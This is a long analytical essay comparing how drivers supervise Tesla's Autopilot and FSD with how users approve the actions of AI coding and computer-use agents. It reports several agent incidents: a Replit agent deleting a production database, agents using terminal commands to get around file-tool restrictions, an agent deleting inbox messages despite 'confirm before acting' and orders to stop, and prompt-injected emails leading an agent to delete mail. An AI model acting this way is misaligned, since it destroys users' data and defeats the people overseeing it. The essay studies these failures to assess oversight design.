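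The evidence that drivers pay less attention when using such a system is therefore stronger than the evidence that their attention declines steadily over weeks. Neither result shows how often drivers crashed, and some of these drivers may have waited for empty stretches of road to eat.

### Learning the rhythm of the reminders

Carmakers try to counter inattention with reminders. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to the reminders from Tesla's Autopilot. Their 14 participants, who had never used such a system, each drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month.

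The car estimated the driver's attention from the turning force applied to the steering wheel. When it detected too little, it displayed a small icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, it added tones, and finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could stop the sequence by nudging the steering wheel or turning one of its scroll wheels.

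The volunteers triggered 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. In roughly half of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. In 126 cases, drivers who weren't holding the wheel silenced the alert by moving it with another part of the body, such as a knee.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car escalated its alerts. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by nine. Drivers also took their hands off again about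 a second sooner after an alert ended.

The alerts even drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage alert and 56% during it, mostly because they turned to the display where the alert appeared. They were responding to a prompt about attention without paying much attention to the road, which is close to the approval fatigue described earlier. Drivers who have too little to do can therefore also get too many prompts.

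Mueller and colleagues concluded that if drivers learn the rules of a safeguard this quickly, a stricter one could teach better habits. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, which suggests that losing the feature was a deterrent. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so this evidence comes mostly from one person. The researchers examined behavior only around alerts, not over whole trips, and every participant was new to both the car and Autopilot. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if people are taught that paying attention means nudging the wheel, "that's exactly what they'll do".

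### The recall of December 2023

By the time that study came out, Tesla had changed the reminders. On December 12, 2023, it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, which covers 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every Tesla on American roads. Tesla conceded in the report that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation.

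Tesla's remedy was a software update, with changes that depended on the car's hardware. The update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks when a driver turned the feature on, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, but the update did not confine it to them. The company added supervision and left the operating domain largely unchanged. Judging by the behavior of the 14 volunteers, suspension was the most promising part of the remedy because drivers couldn't dismiss it by nudging the steering wheel. With more prominent alerts, drivers may only have learned to respond sooner.

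On the day it closed the original investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and the agency's own preliminary tests. Tesla had told the agency that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could readily reverse that part. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released related updates outside the recall.

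Twenty crashes are weak evidence against the remedy, because even a good remedy would not prevent every crash and the document gives no mileage. The opt-in is a more serious weakness, because a driver who wants to look at a phone has little reason to switch on an extra check and can switch it off if it gets in the way.

Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure the update's effect on drivers. The timeline in a Digital Trends overview, published after a crash in October 2026, lists the opening of the recall query but no outcome.

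### Crash counts without miles

This evidence doesn't show whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall. A person who glances away more often might still crash less if the car brakes well. To find out, researchers would need to compare crashes per mile with and without the system on similar roads.

Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot. According to NHTSA, it typically expresses them as miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar protective device. The agency objects that Tesla doesn't learn of some crashes, even severe ones. A car can report a crash only if it has a cellular connection and its antenna survives, and Tesla largely receives data on crashes in which such a device deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. Comparing Tesla's rate with a national rate for all police-reported crashes would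 therefore make Tesla look about 5.6 times safer (1 ÷ 0.18) even if its cars crashed just as often.

Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids that mistake but runs into another, because people use Autopilot mostly where driving is easy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a Tesla crashes once every two million miles on highways and once every half million miles elsewhere, and that Autopilot makes no difference at all. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways but only 30% of manual miles are, then:

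- Autopilot: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 crashes per million miles
- Manual driving: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55 crashes per million miles

Autopilot would appear 2.4 times safer without preventing a single crash.

The case against Tesla is also limited by the lack of a reliable count of the miles driven, which is needed to turn the 467 crashes into a rate. Most rival makers rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so they probably hear of fewer. NHTSA therefore based its finding on details such as how long each hazard was visible and whether the driver could have avoided it, rather than on a simple comparison of rates.

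Insurance data offer a partial check, since an insurer knows which cars it covers. In 2020, IIHS said that field tests had suggested safety benefits from adaptive cruise control, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed similar benefits from adding lane centering. This doesn't prove that lane centering causes harm, and the software has changed a great deal since then.

### Fewer reminders and sleeping drivers

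Most of the recent concern is about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which can obey traffic signals and change lanes. NHTSA's count of 956 crashes included 75 with the test version of FSD, but the agency based its findings on 467 crashes that excluded those 75, so conclusions about Autopilot do not necessarily apply to FSD.

Since 2024, FSD has monitored drivers' attention mainly with a cabin camera that tracks their face and eyes, according to Digital Trends. In principle this is an improvement on the steering-wheel sensor. But Tesla's manual says that camera monitoring won't activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Some owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads.

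Elon Musk has presented fewer reminders to pay attention as a selling point. SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* reports his claim that version 14.3.3 of FSD "nags" drivers less. Asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Nearly every American state bans texting at the wheel, and Tesla still officially requires drivers to be fully attentive with their hands on the wheel.

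A drop in reminders has at least two possible explanations. The camera may have become better at recognizing when drivers are watching the road, which would mean fewer false alarms like those that bothered the Model 3 volunteers. Or Tesla may now allow longer lapses in attention. Musk's claim fits both explanations, but his answer about texting makes the second harder to dismiss.

In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US Transportation Secretary to act on misuse of Autopilot and FSD. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) says he cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. The count is a poor measure of how often drivers sleep because it depends on what people film and post, and some videos could be staged. Still, each genuine video shows a failure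 of the car's driver monitoring. In November 2026 police in Ottawa stopped a Model Y driver with closed eyes and hands off the wheel. The charge carried a C$490 penalty.

Inattention matters more if the car also fails to detect that its view is degraded, because a driver who has come to rely on warnings may get none when they matter most. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an inquiry into that problem to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles with FSD. Digital Trends reports that it followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Investigators are examining whether the software detects when glare, dust or something else in the air degrades its view, and whether it warns the driver.

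On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. They were investigating an earlier fatal crash, and flares and cones marked the closure. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. Nobody has independently confirmed that the system was active. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was on and what reminders it gave the driver to pay attention.

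If the driver's account is right, the crash repeats the pattern that led NHTSA to investigate Autopilot in 2021, this time in a newer system with a camera meant to detect a sleeping driver. If FSD was off, the crash is not evidence of how well the monitoring works.

The following month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal filings that list Autopilot or FSD as engaged. The public can see only redacted versions of those filings.

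## Coding agents go from suggestions to running commands, 2021 to early 2026

AI coding tools started with less power than Autopilot had at its launch. On June 29, 2021, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, released a preview of Copilot, which suggested lines or whole functions as the programmer typed (GitHub, 2021). Copilot fit the first of the four arrangements described earlier, in which the system only suggests.

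Less than five years later, Copilot had a setting that let it approve its own actions and work until a task was complete. Microsoft's release notes for VS Code, the code editor where this version of Copilot runs, give the dates of the steps in between.

### Copilot starts running commands

In early 2025 GitHub introduced agent mode, in which Copilot works through a programming task in a loop, editing files, checking for errors and correcting them. GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot could also "suggest terminal commands and ask you to execute them". These are typed instructions to the computer that can do most of what the user can, from running a test to deleting a folder.

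Nikolic (2025), in *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)*, described safeguards under which the editor displayed every tool call, terminal commands needed approval, and the user could undo the last edit. From the start, then, agent mode ran commands only after approval, but its handling of file edits was closer to acting and informing, since it made the changes first and let the user reverse them. This division was sensible because an editor can restore a file's old text but can't reverse everything a command might do.

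The same post listed features the team planned to build next, including the "ability to auto-approve specific terminal commands". As with Tesla's stalk confirmation, the makers already expected to loosen the approval step when they introduced it. Tesla specified how many miles it wanted to drive first, but Nikolic's list includes no test that agent mode had to pass.

The first exception came within weeks, in March 2025, when GitHub let agent mode run a project's build tasks (the commands that turn source code into a working program) without waiting for an instruction (GitHub, 2025). Users who didn't want this had to turn it off.

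Microsoft's *March 2025 (version 1.99)* (2025) brought agent mode to the stable edition of VS Code in April and added an experimental setting that approved every tool call automatically. In June, a user complained to Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, about "clicking 'Continue' like it's my full-time job". According to Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025), Dohmke recommended the automatic approval setting.

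The more cautious option that Nikolic had promised arrived only on July 9, in Microsoft's *June 2025 (version 1.102)* (2025). It gave users an allow list of commands that could run without approval and a deny list that overrode it. If a command chained several others together, each one had to be on the allow list. The allow list was empty by default, though Microsoft was considering filling it with commands that mostly display information. Feature creep in this case did not proceed by the smallest available steps, since for about three months a user tired of approving harmless test runs could automatically approve everything but not the tests alone.

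An allow list is also less precise than it looks. One of Microsoft's examples allows any command that begins with "npm run", which runs a script defined in the project's files. The user approves the name of the script, but the agent may have changed what the script does since then.

### A step back, then two forward

In September 2025 Microsoft tightened several settings. Its *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) acknowledges that users had been turning on the approve-everything setting "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically. Microsoft added a warning it called "deservedly scary-looking" and renamed the setting without carrying over users' choices, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again.

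The same release made automatic approval of terminal commands opt-in. It also made Copilot require confirmation by default for edits to files outside the project, system folders and configuration files whose names begin with a dot, some of which it could previously make on its own. This is evidence against the view that permissions only expand. It is also a better response to misuse than Tesla's opt-in remedy, because users who did nothing got the safer setting.

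The February 2026 release made approve-everything easier to reach. Users could switch it on or off by typing "/autoApprove" or "/yolo" in the chat box, according to GitHub (2026), which suggested combining it with a sandbox for terminal commands. The following month's releases added a menu with three permission levels:

- Default Approvals follows the user's existing approval settings.
- Bypass Approvals skips the confirmation prompts.
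- Autopilot, then in preview, also retries automatically after errors and continues until the task is complete. GitHub (2026) describes it as needing no manual approvals.

Neowin's *Microsoft switches to weekly releases of Visual Studio Code* explains that the level applied to a single session and that the user could change it at any time. Version 1.124 later enabled Autopilot for all users, although Techzine's *VS Code 1.124 Autopilot enabled by default* notes that a separate setting controls each user's default.

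Under Bypass Approvals and Autopilot, the arrangement between person and machine depends on whether the programmer is watching. The agent acts unless vetoed if the programmer watches the screen, ready to press stop, but it acts and informs if the programmer goes to lunch. Tesla's system checks, though imperfectly, that someone is still able to intervene, whereas a coding agent that needs no approvals can keep going with nobody present.

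### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Other makers made different choices about when an agent should ask before acting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the defaults of six coding agents, four of which are shown in the table. The last column covers each agent's built-in file tools but not its terminal commands.

| | Edits to project files | Terminal commands | Files outside the project |
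|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Asks first | Asks first; sandbox optional | Asks first |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Goes ahead | Uses a sandbox; asks before rerunning a failed command outside it | Asks before reading; cannot write |
| Cursor | Goes ahead | Uses a sandbox; asks before rerunning a failed command outside it | Goes ahead |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks first | Asks first; sandbox optional | No access |

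The entry for Copilot's edits conflicts with Microsoft's statement in its September 2025 release notes that agent mode can edit project files autonomously. The user decides afterwards whether to keep the changes, and Zhong and colleagues may have counted this as asking.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the strictest default of the four for ordinary work. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it asked before running commands or modifying files. In early 2026, users who wanted fewer prompts had to loosen the settings themselves. They could write rules allowing particular kinds of action, and many wrote broad ones for convenience, such as a rule allowing any Python program. That is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet. Users could also remove all the prompts by starting Claude Code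 with the flag "--dangerously-skip-permissions". That August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated reviewer would take over approvals by default on most plans.

Codex and Cursor combined two of the four arrangements. The agent acted unless vetoed inside the project and the sandbox, and asked for approval mainly when a command had to leave the sandbox. The sandbox limits the agent's operating domain, so the protection doesn't depend on someone reading each command. But if it blocks legitimate work, as Zhong and colleagues found it often does, the user faces more prompts and has a reason to switch it off. Cursor also let its built-in tools edit files outside the project, with only a best-effort list of files to block. The comparison covers these products at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether earlier versions asked more often.

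Zhong and colleagues give an example of how approving one action in Codex can also permit many later ones. A user asks it to replace a word in a file one folder above the project. Codex displays a dense line of code that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result. One of the possible answers is "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", a command that rewrites files in place. A user who chooses that answer approves the one-word change and also allows later commands of that kind to run without a prompt, whichever files they rewrite.

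Approval prompts were still common in early 2026. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found approval prompts in 15. They complain that "always allow" answers keep widening an agent's permissions and that no product has a principled way to narrow them again. Microsoft's reset in September 2025 did narrow permissions, but only once and for everybody, including people who had chosen the setting carefully.

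### What Claude Code's users did with their settings

A list of settings doesn't show how people use them. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published on February 18, which analyzed records of how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. It found three changes:

- Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full auto-approval. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.
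- Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the time between Claude starting work and stopping, whether because it has finished, has a question or the user has stepped in.
- The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The third result is for the 99.9th percentile of turn length, so only one turn in a thousand lasted longer. The median turn took around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The earlier growth had been smooth across several model releases, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause.

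In Anthropic's interpretation, people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Figures from Anthropic's own staff give this some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the staff had just stopped paying attention, their results would probably not have improved so much. However, Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and an agent can damage something while completing a task.

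The same figures also fit the view that oversight fades. The share of sessions in which nobody approved anything doubled, and even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Many interruptions also had reasons other than stopping a harmful action. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users made 32% to supply missing technical context or corrections. They made another 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 19% because they had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements.

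A higher rate of interruption per turn doesn't have to mean closer supervision. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of interrupting at each action, however experienced they are:

- In a turn of 5 actions, the chance of an interruption is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.
- In a turn of 10 actions, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

If experienced users gave Claude tasks with twice as many actions per turn, their interruption rate would roughly double without their watching any more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain part of the increase.

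The rise in auto-approval may also partly reflect which users reached high session counts. The analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it had averaged at least five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. To show that experience changes habits, Anthropic would have to track the same users' choices from their first session to their 750th.

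Anthropic also examined other companies' agents that run on its models. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible.

None of these data show what the users were looking at. The researchers who lent people cars could tell from video whether a driver's eyes were on the road, but a log of an auto-approved session looks the same whether the programmer read every line as it appeared or none. Logs also don't show whether people who approved each action by hand read what they approved. Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and describes approval fatigue developing over time. But a careful person supervising a fairly good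 agent would also approve most actions, so the 93% figure doesn't show how many approvals were careless.

To tell which of the two interpretations is right, Anthropic would need to compare how often agents carried out harmful actions in similar tasks with and without auto-approval. In its policy advice, Anthropic warns that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". That may be right, but the study didn't measure safety benefits, and Anthropic sells the product that such rules would slow down.

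### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, an online programming platform, deleted a production database (one that a live service depends on). Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to an overly broad sandbox configuration that let the agent write to production resources during a development task.

This explanation is about access and leaves open whether the agent had to ask before acting. A confirmation prompt would have helped if it had made clear that the command would erase live data and somebody had read it. A prompt showing only a database command could have looked like routine development work. Denying the agent write access to the live database would have prevented the deletion even if nobody was paying attention, so the wider operating domain seems to have mattered more than any missing confirmation.

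In December 2025 Amazon had an outage involving Kiro, its own coding agent, and attributed it to user error. That could mean at least two things. An engineer may have approved a destructive action, in which case there was a confirmation step but it didn't prevent the mistake. Or an engineer may have given the agent more access than the task required, which let it do damage without asking again. In the second case, narrower access or a confirmation just before the destructive action might have helped. As with Tesla's answer to Consumer Reports, a company can be right about who was responsible and still have a product that makes the error easy to make.

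### What 290 reports say about approval

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report software problems. The researchers confirmed harm in 158 of the reports. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and the remaining 83 described a flaw without showing actual damage.

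The 207 incidents and attacks mostly involved agents overwriting or deleting files, and 17% involved leaked secrets such as passwords. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many systems that character stands for the user's home directory, and because the agent hadn't marked it as an ordinary character, it deleted the whole directory. An experienced programmer who read that command in a prompt might well have stopped it, but many others wouldn't have recognized the danger.

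The researchers assigned one or more causes to each of the 290 reports. They labeled 100 by hand to develop their categories, then had an AI agent label the full set and reviewed its output. User review was a cause in 105 reports.

In 80 cases, the user had turned on auto-approval, which let actions go ahead without prompts. Restoring the prompts could have helped prevent the damage only if the user had noticed the one harmful request among what Zhong and colleagues describe as hundreds in a session. Asking for confirmation more selectively might have worked better. One Cursor user switched off a protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A request to confirm the list of files would have interrupted that user just once, before the deletion.

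In 31 reports, a confirmation prompt appeared but didn't give the user enough information to make a good decision. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine because programmers often install software that way, but the command runs whatever code is in the file, and the prompt doesn't display that code. Showing which files the command would change could help in such cases, but asking more often would not.

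Denying an agent permission doesn't always stop it either. In 77 reports, agents used terminal commands to get around rules that applied only to their built-in tools. For instance, a user might block an agent's file reader from opening a password file and reasonably believe the file is protected, but the agent could still display it with a command.

The 80 reports do not show that auto-approval makes damage more likely. They are 28% of the total, which is within the range Anthropic gives for the share of Claude Code sessions that use full auto-approval (20% to a little over 40%, depending on the user's experience). The two sets of data are too different to show whether auto-approved sessions are overrepresented among the reports. The reports cover 13 products and include flaws that never harmed anyone. People who had turned off the prompts may also have been less willing to report the result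 publicly, or may not have mentioned the setting when they did. A real comparison would need the number of sessions run in each permission mode, adjusted for session length and kind of work. The makers of these tools are best placed to collect that information.

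## Computer-use agents begin to act unattended, 2024 to 2026

A coding agent works mainly on a software project's files, while a computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop by clicking and typing, so it can reach almost anything its user can, including email, shops and private messages. The makers of computer-use agents had to decide which actions needed a person's approval and whether that person had to be present.

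### Anthropic leaves confirmation to developers

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* announced a public beta for developers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could now use tool calls to click and type on a computer desktop.

Developers decided which actions, if any, needed approval. Anthropic's documentation, *Computer use (beta)*, advised asking a person to confirm decisions with real consequences and anything that required consent, such as making a financial transaction or accepting a website's terms of service. It also recommended running the agent on an isolated virtual machine and keeping login details away from it. Anthropic repeated the advice in its documentation for the later Claude 4 models.

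Companies first built confirmation steps into computer-use agents when they released products for ordinary users, so the history of these agents doesn't begin with a strict rule that companies later relaxed.

### Operator asks first and sometimes makes the user watch

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, to American subscribers to its Pro plan. The agent used a browser in the cloud, and users could watch it work in real time, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes four kinds of control:

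- The user takes over to enter login details or payment information.
- Operator asks for approval before a significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email.
- It declines some tasks altogether, including banking transactions and decisions on job applications.
- On sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, the user has to supervise it closely. OpenAI calls this watch mode.

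In watch mode, Operator pauses when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). This resembles Tesla's check for hands on the wheel and has a similar weakness, because a user can stay active on the page without following what the agent is doing.

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were more serious: the model emailed the wrong person, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, ordered the wrong food, and twice removed email labels in bulk.

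OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. The two figures are close enough to suggest that OpenAI counted nearly every question as a mistake prevented. But a question only helps if the user notices the problem. If users catch a share *c* of the mistakes put in front of them, confirmations prevent 0.92 × *c* of the total:

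- Users who catch every mistake prevent 92%.
- Users who catch half prevent 46%.

Unlike Tesla's lane-change confirmation, which applies to every proposed lane change when it is switched on, Operator's confirmations depended on the model having learned when to ask. The 92% figure means that it failed to ask in about one case in twelve.

According to Futurism, one early user found Operator "simply too slow" but was also annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed some. OpenAI built Operator into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent" in July 2025.

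### Claude in Chrome changes its rules

Anthropic released its browser agent, a Chrome extension, to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* says the extension asked for users' approval before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Users could opt into an experimental "autonomous mode", which kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. By December, Anthropic had opened the extension to all its paid plans.

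With its general release in 2026, Claude in Chrome no longer needed a person's approval for every action. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, an automated reviewer now checks whether each action is safe and matches the user's request, but users can turn the reviewer off and approve actions themselves. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three permission modes: manual approval, automatic approval and "Skip all approvals", which has no automatic checks on the agent's actions. Automatic approval is the default when the extension runs as part of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

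| | Operator, January 2025 | Claude in Chrome, August 2025 | Claude in Chrome, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Asks before placing an order | Asks first | Not allowed |
| Messages and posts | Asks before sending an email | Asks before publishing | Automated reviewer decides in automatic mode |
| Sensitive information | User types in logins and payment details | Asks before sharing personal data | Asks before entering it; may not handle card details |

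The changes didn't all go in the same direction. In every permission mode, Anthropic now forbids the agent from creating accounts, making permanent deletions, and making purchases that once needed only a confirmation. But the agent doesn't always need permission to send a message in the user's name. For those messages, Anthropic advises users to stay close and review the agent's work, or return to manual approval.

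Anthropic published more evidence for this change than Tesla did when it made lane-change confirmation optional. Much of it concerns prompt injection, in which hidden instructions redirect an agent. In the 2025 pilot, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time in autonomous mode without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called the second figure a "catastrophic failure rate", though he noted that the default settings required much more user involvement. In a later test with stronger attacks and no additional safeguards, 17.6% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the newer Opus 5. With the automated reviewer and a screening system for web content, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, another new model.

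Anthropic reported these results on its own product. They measure resistance to deliberate attacks, so they provide little information about ordinary mistakes such as OpenAI's misdirected email, which can happen on a harmless page.

### The user goes elsewhere

Removing a confirmation step is a separate change from leaving an agent unattended, since a user can watch an agent that never asks for confirmation or walk away from one that waits for approval. Anthropic enabled unattended use through scheduled tasks, which it added to the Chrome extension during the 2025 pilot, and through work that users start from a phone.

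In March 2026 Anthropic introduced Dispatch, which lets users give Claude a task from their phone and find the finished work on their computer. A week later, it let Claude control the mouse, keyboard and screen "while you're away" (*Put Claude to work on your computer*, 2026). The computer had to be awake with the desktop app running. Users had to turn the feature on, and Claude had to ask before using a new application. Anthropic warns that a user can reach everything on the desktop from the phone through Claude.

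According to Anthropic's documentation, a Dispatch task that needs permission, for instance to run a command, forwards the request to the user. If the user doesn't reply within ten minutes, the software denies the request and the task continues without that action. This keeps the main advantage of approval over a veto, since the action doesn't happen unless the user agrees to it. It also gives a user who returns to half-finished work a reason to loosen the settings.

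When Dispatch starts a coding task in a folder that Cowork can also reach, the task ignores the settings stored there, including the project's permission rules, because an earlier Cowork task could have changed them. This stops an agent from widening its own permissions, but it also means the task ignores any restrictions the user wrote there.

Scheduled tasks in Cowork originally ran only while the computer was awake with the desktop app open, TechRadar reported. They can now run in the cloud, even when the computer is asleep. On individual plans, tasks created on the user's computer move to the cloud automatically, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*. Closing a laptop used to be a crude way to stop these tasks, but it no longer stops many of them. The cloud version has a narrower operating domain. It can use online services the user has connected and files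 saved to the user's Claude account, but a task that needs a folder on the computer still runs only while the computer is awake.

The user chooses an approval mode when setting up a scheduled task by hand. If the task needs a tool the user has marked "Always ask", the task may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. Claude Code's cloud tasks can also start without a set time, in response to an event on GitHub or a request from another program.

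### Stopping an agent and stopping a summoned car

Tesla's Summon also lets a person leave the controls while the machine keeps working. The table compares its 2024 version with Dispatch and with scheduled tasks in the cloud.

| | Actually Smart Summon | Dispatch | Scheduled cloud task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The user presses and holds a button | The user sends a message | The schedule |
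| If the user does nothing more | The car stops | Work continues, but requests for permission expire after ten minutes | Work continues and the task runs again next time |
| How the user stops it | Lets go of the button | Tells Claude to stop | Pauses or deletes the task |
| What the user can see | The car, or views from its cameras | The status of each task and a transcript of its steps | The results and a list of past runs |

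Summon requires the user's continuous approval, whereas both kinds of agent task need approval only once and then continue unless the user notices a reason to stop them. Operator's watch mode was closer to Summon because the work paused when the user left.

Anthropic says users can stop Claude at any point during computer use but doesn't say how long stopping takes. For an absent user, the delay before noticing a problem probably matters more. If an agent takes one action every five seconds and the user first looks at the phone after 20 minutes, even an instant stop would come after 240 actions. A Summon user may have less than a second to react when the car is close to a bollard, but is supposed to be watching.

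An agent's mistakes are also harder to spot than a car's. A Summon user can easily see a bumper moving toward a parked car, although two users still failed to act when snow blocked their cars' cameras. Even a transcript that records every step of an agent's work can require careful reading to find the wrong one. For scheduled work, the transcript is mainly useful for finding and repairing damage.

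The two products have developed in nearly opposite ways. Tesla let users stand farther from the car but made the hold-to-move button compulsory. OpenAI's first browser agent paused on email sites when the user left. A year later, Anthropic was inviting users to have Claude check their email every morning. The contrast is partly unfair because it involves different companies, and reading email for a summary is less dangerous than operating a mailbox. Still, a summoned car has always needed someone nearby, while the main attraction of Dispatch is that the user can leave.

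### The inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described how an open-source agent had deleted messages from her inbox. She had told it to "confirm before acting". It began deleting anyway and didn't stop when she told it to, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which cites a Fast Company article.

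Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. A model that overlooks the instruction can go ahead with deletions unless the surrounding program also holds them back. An order to stop can fail in the same way if it is only another message to the model. A control that shuts down the program or cuts off its access to the mailbox doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

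This short account covers one person's experience and doesn't establish why the agent ignored Yue's order to stop. It does show that watching isn't always enough, because she saw the problem and her order still didn't work.

Anthropic found a related failure in its own tests before the Chrome pilot. A malicious email claimed that messages needed to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic says its later safeguards stopped that attack, and its current rules forbid the agent from permanently deleting email.

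### Can people write useful rules?

A person who won't be there to answer questions can set the limits beforehand. Yan tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 American adults who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and payments. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

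Yan divided the participants into three groups:

- In the first group, 34 people approved or denied every action.
- In the second, 44 people decided only on the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones.
- In the third, 35 people wrote rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

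The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected. Together with their rules, they blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. After adjustment, the gap with the first group was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap with the second was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

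Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving the decision for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. The table shows each group's approval rate for some of these actions.

| Unrequested action | Approved every action | AI model flagged actions | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
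| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
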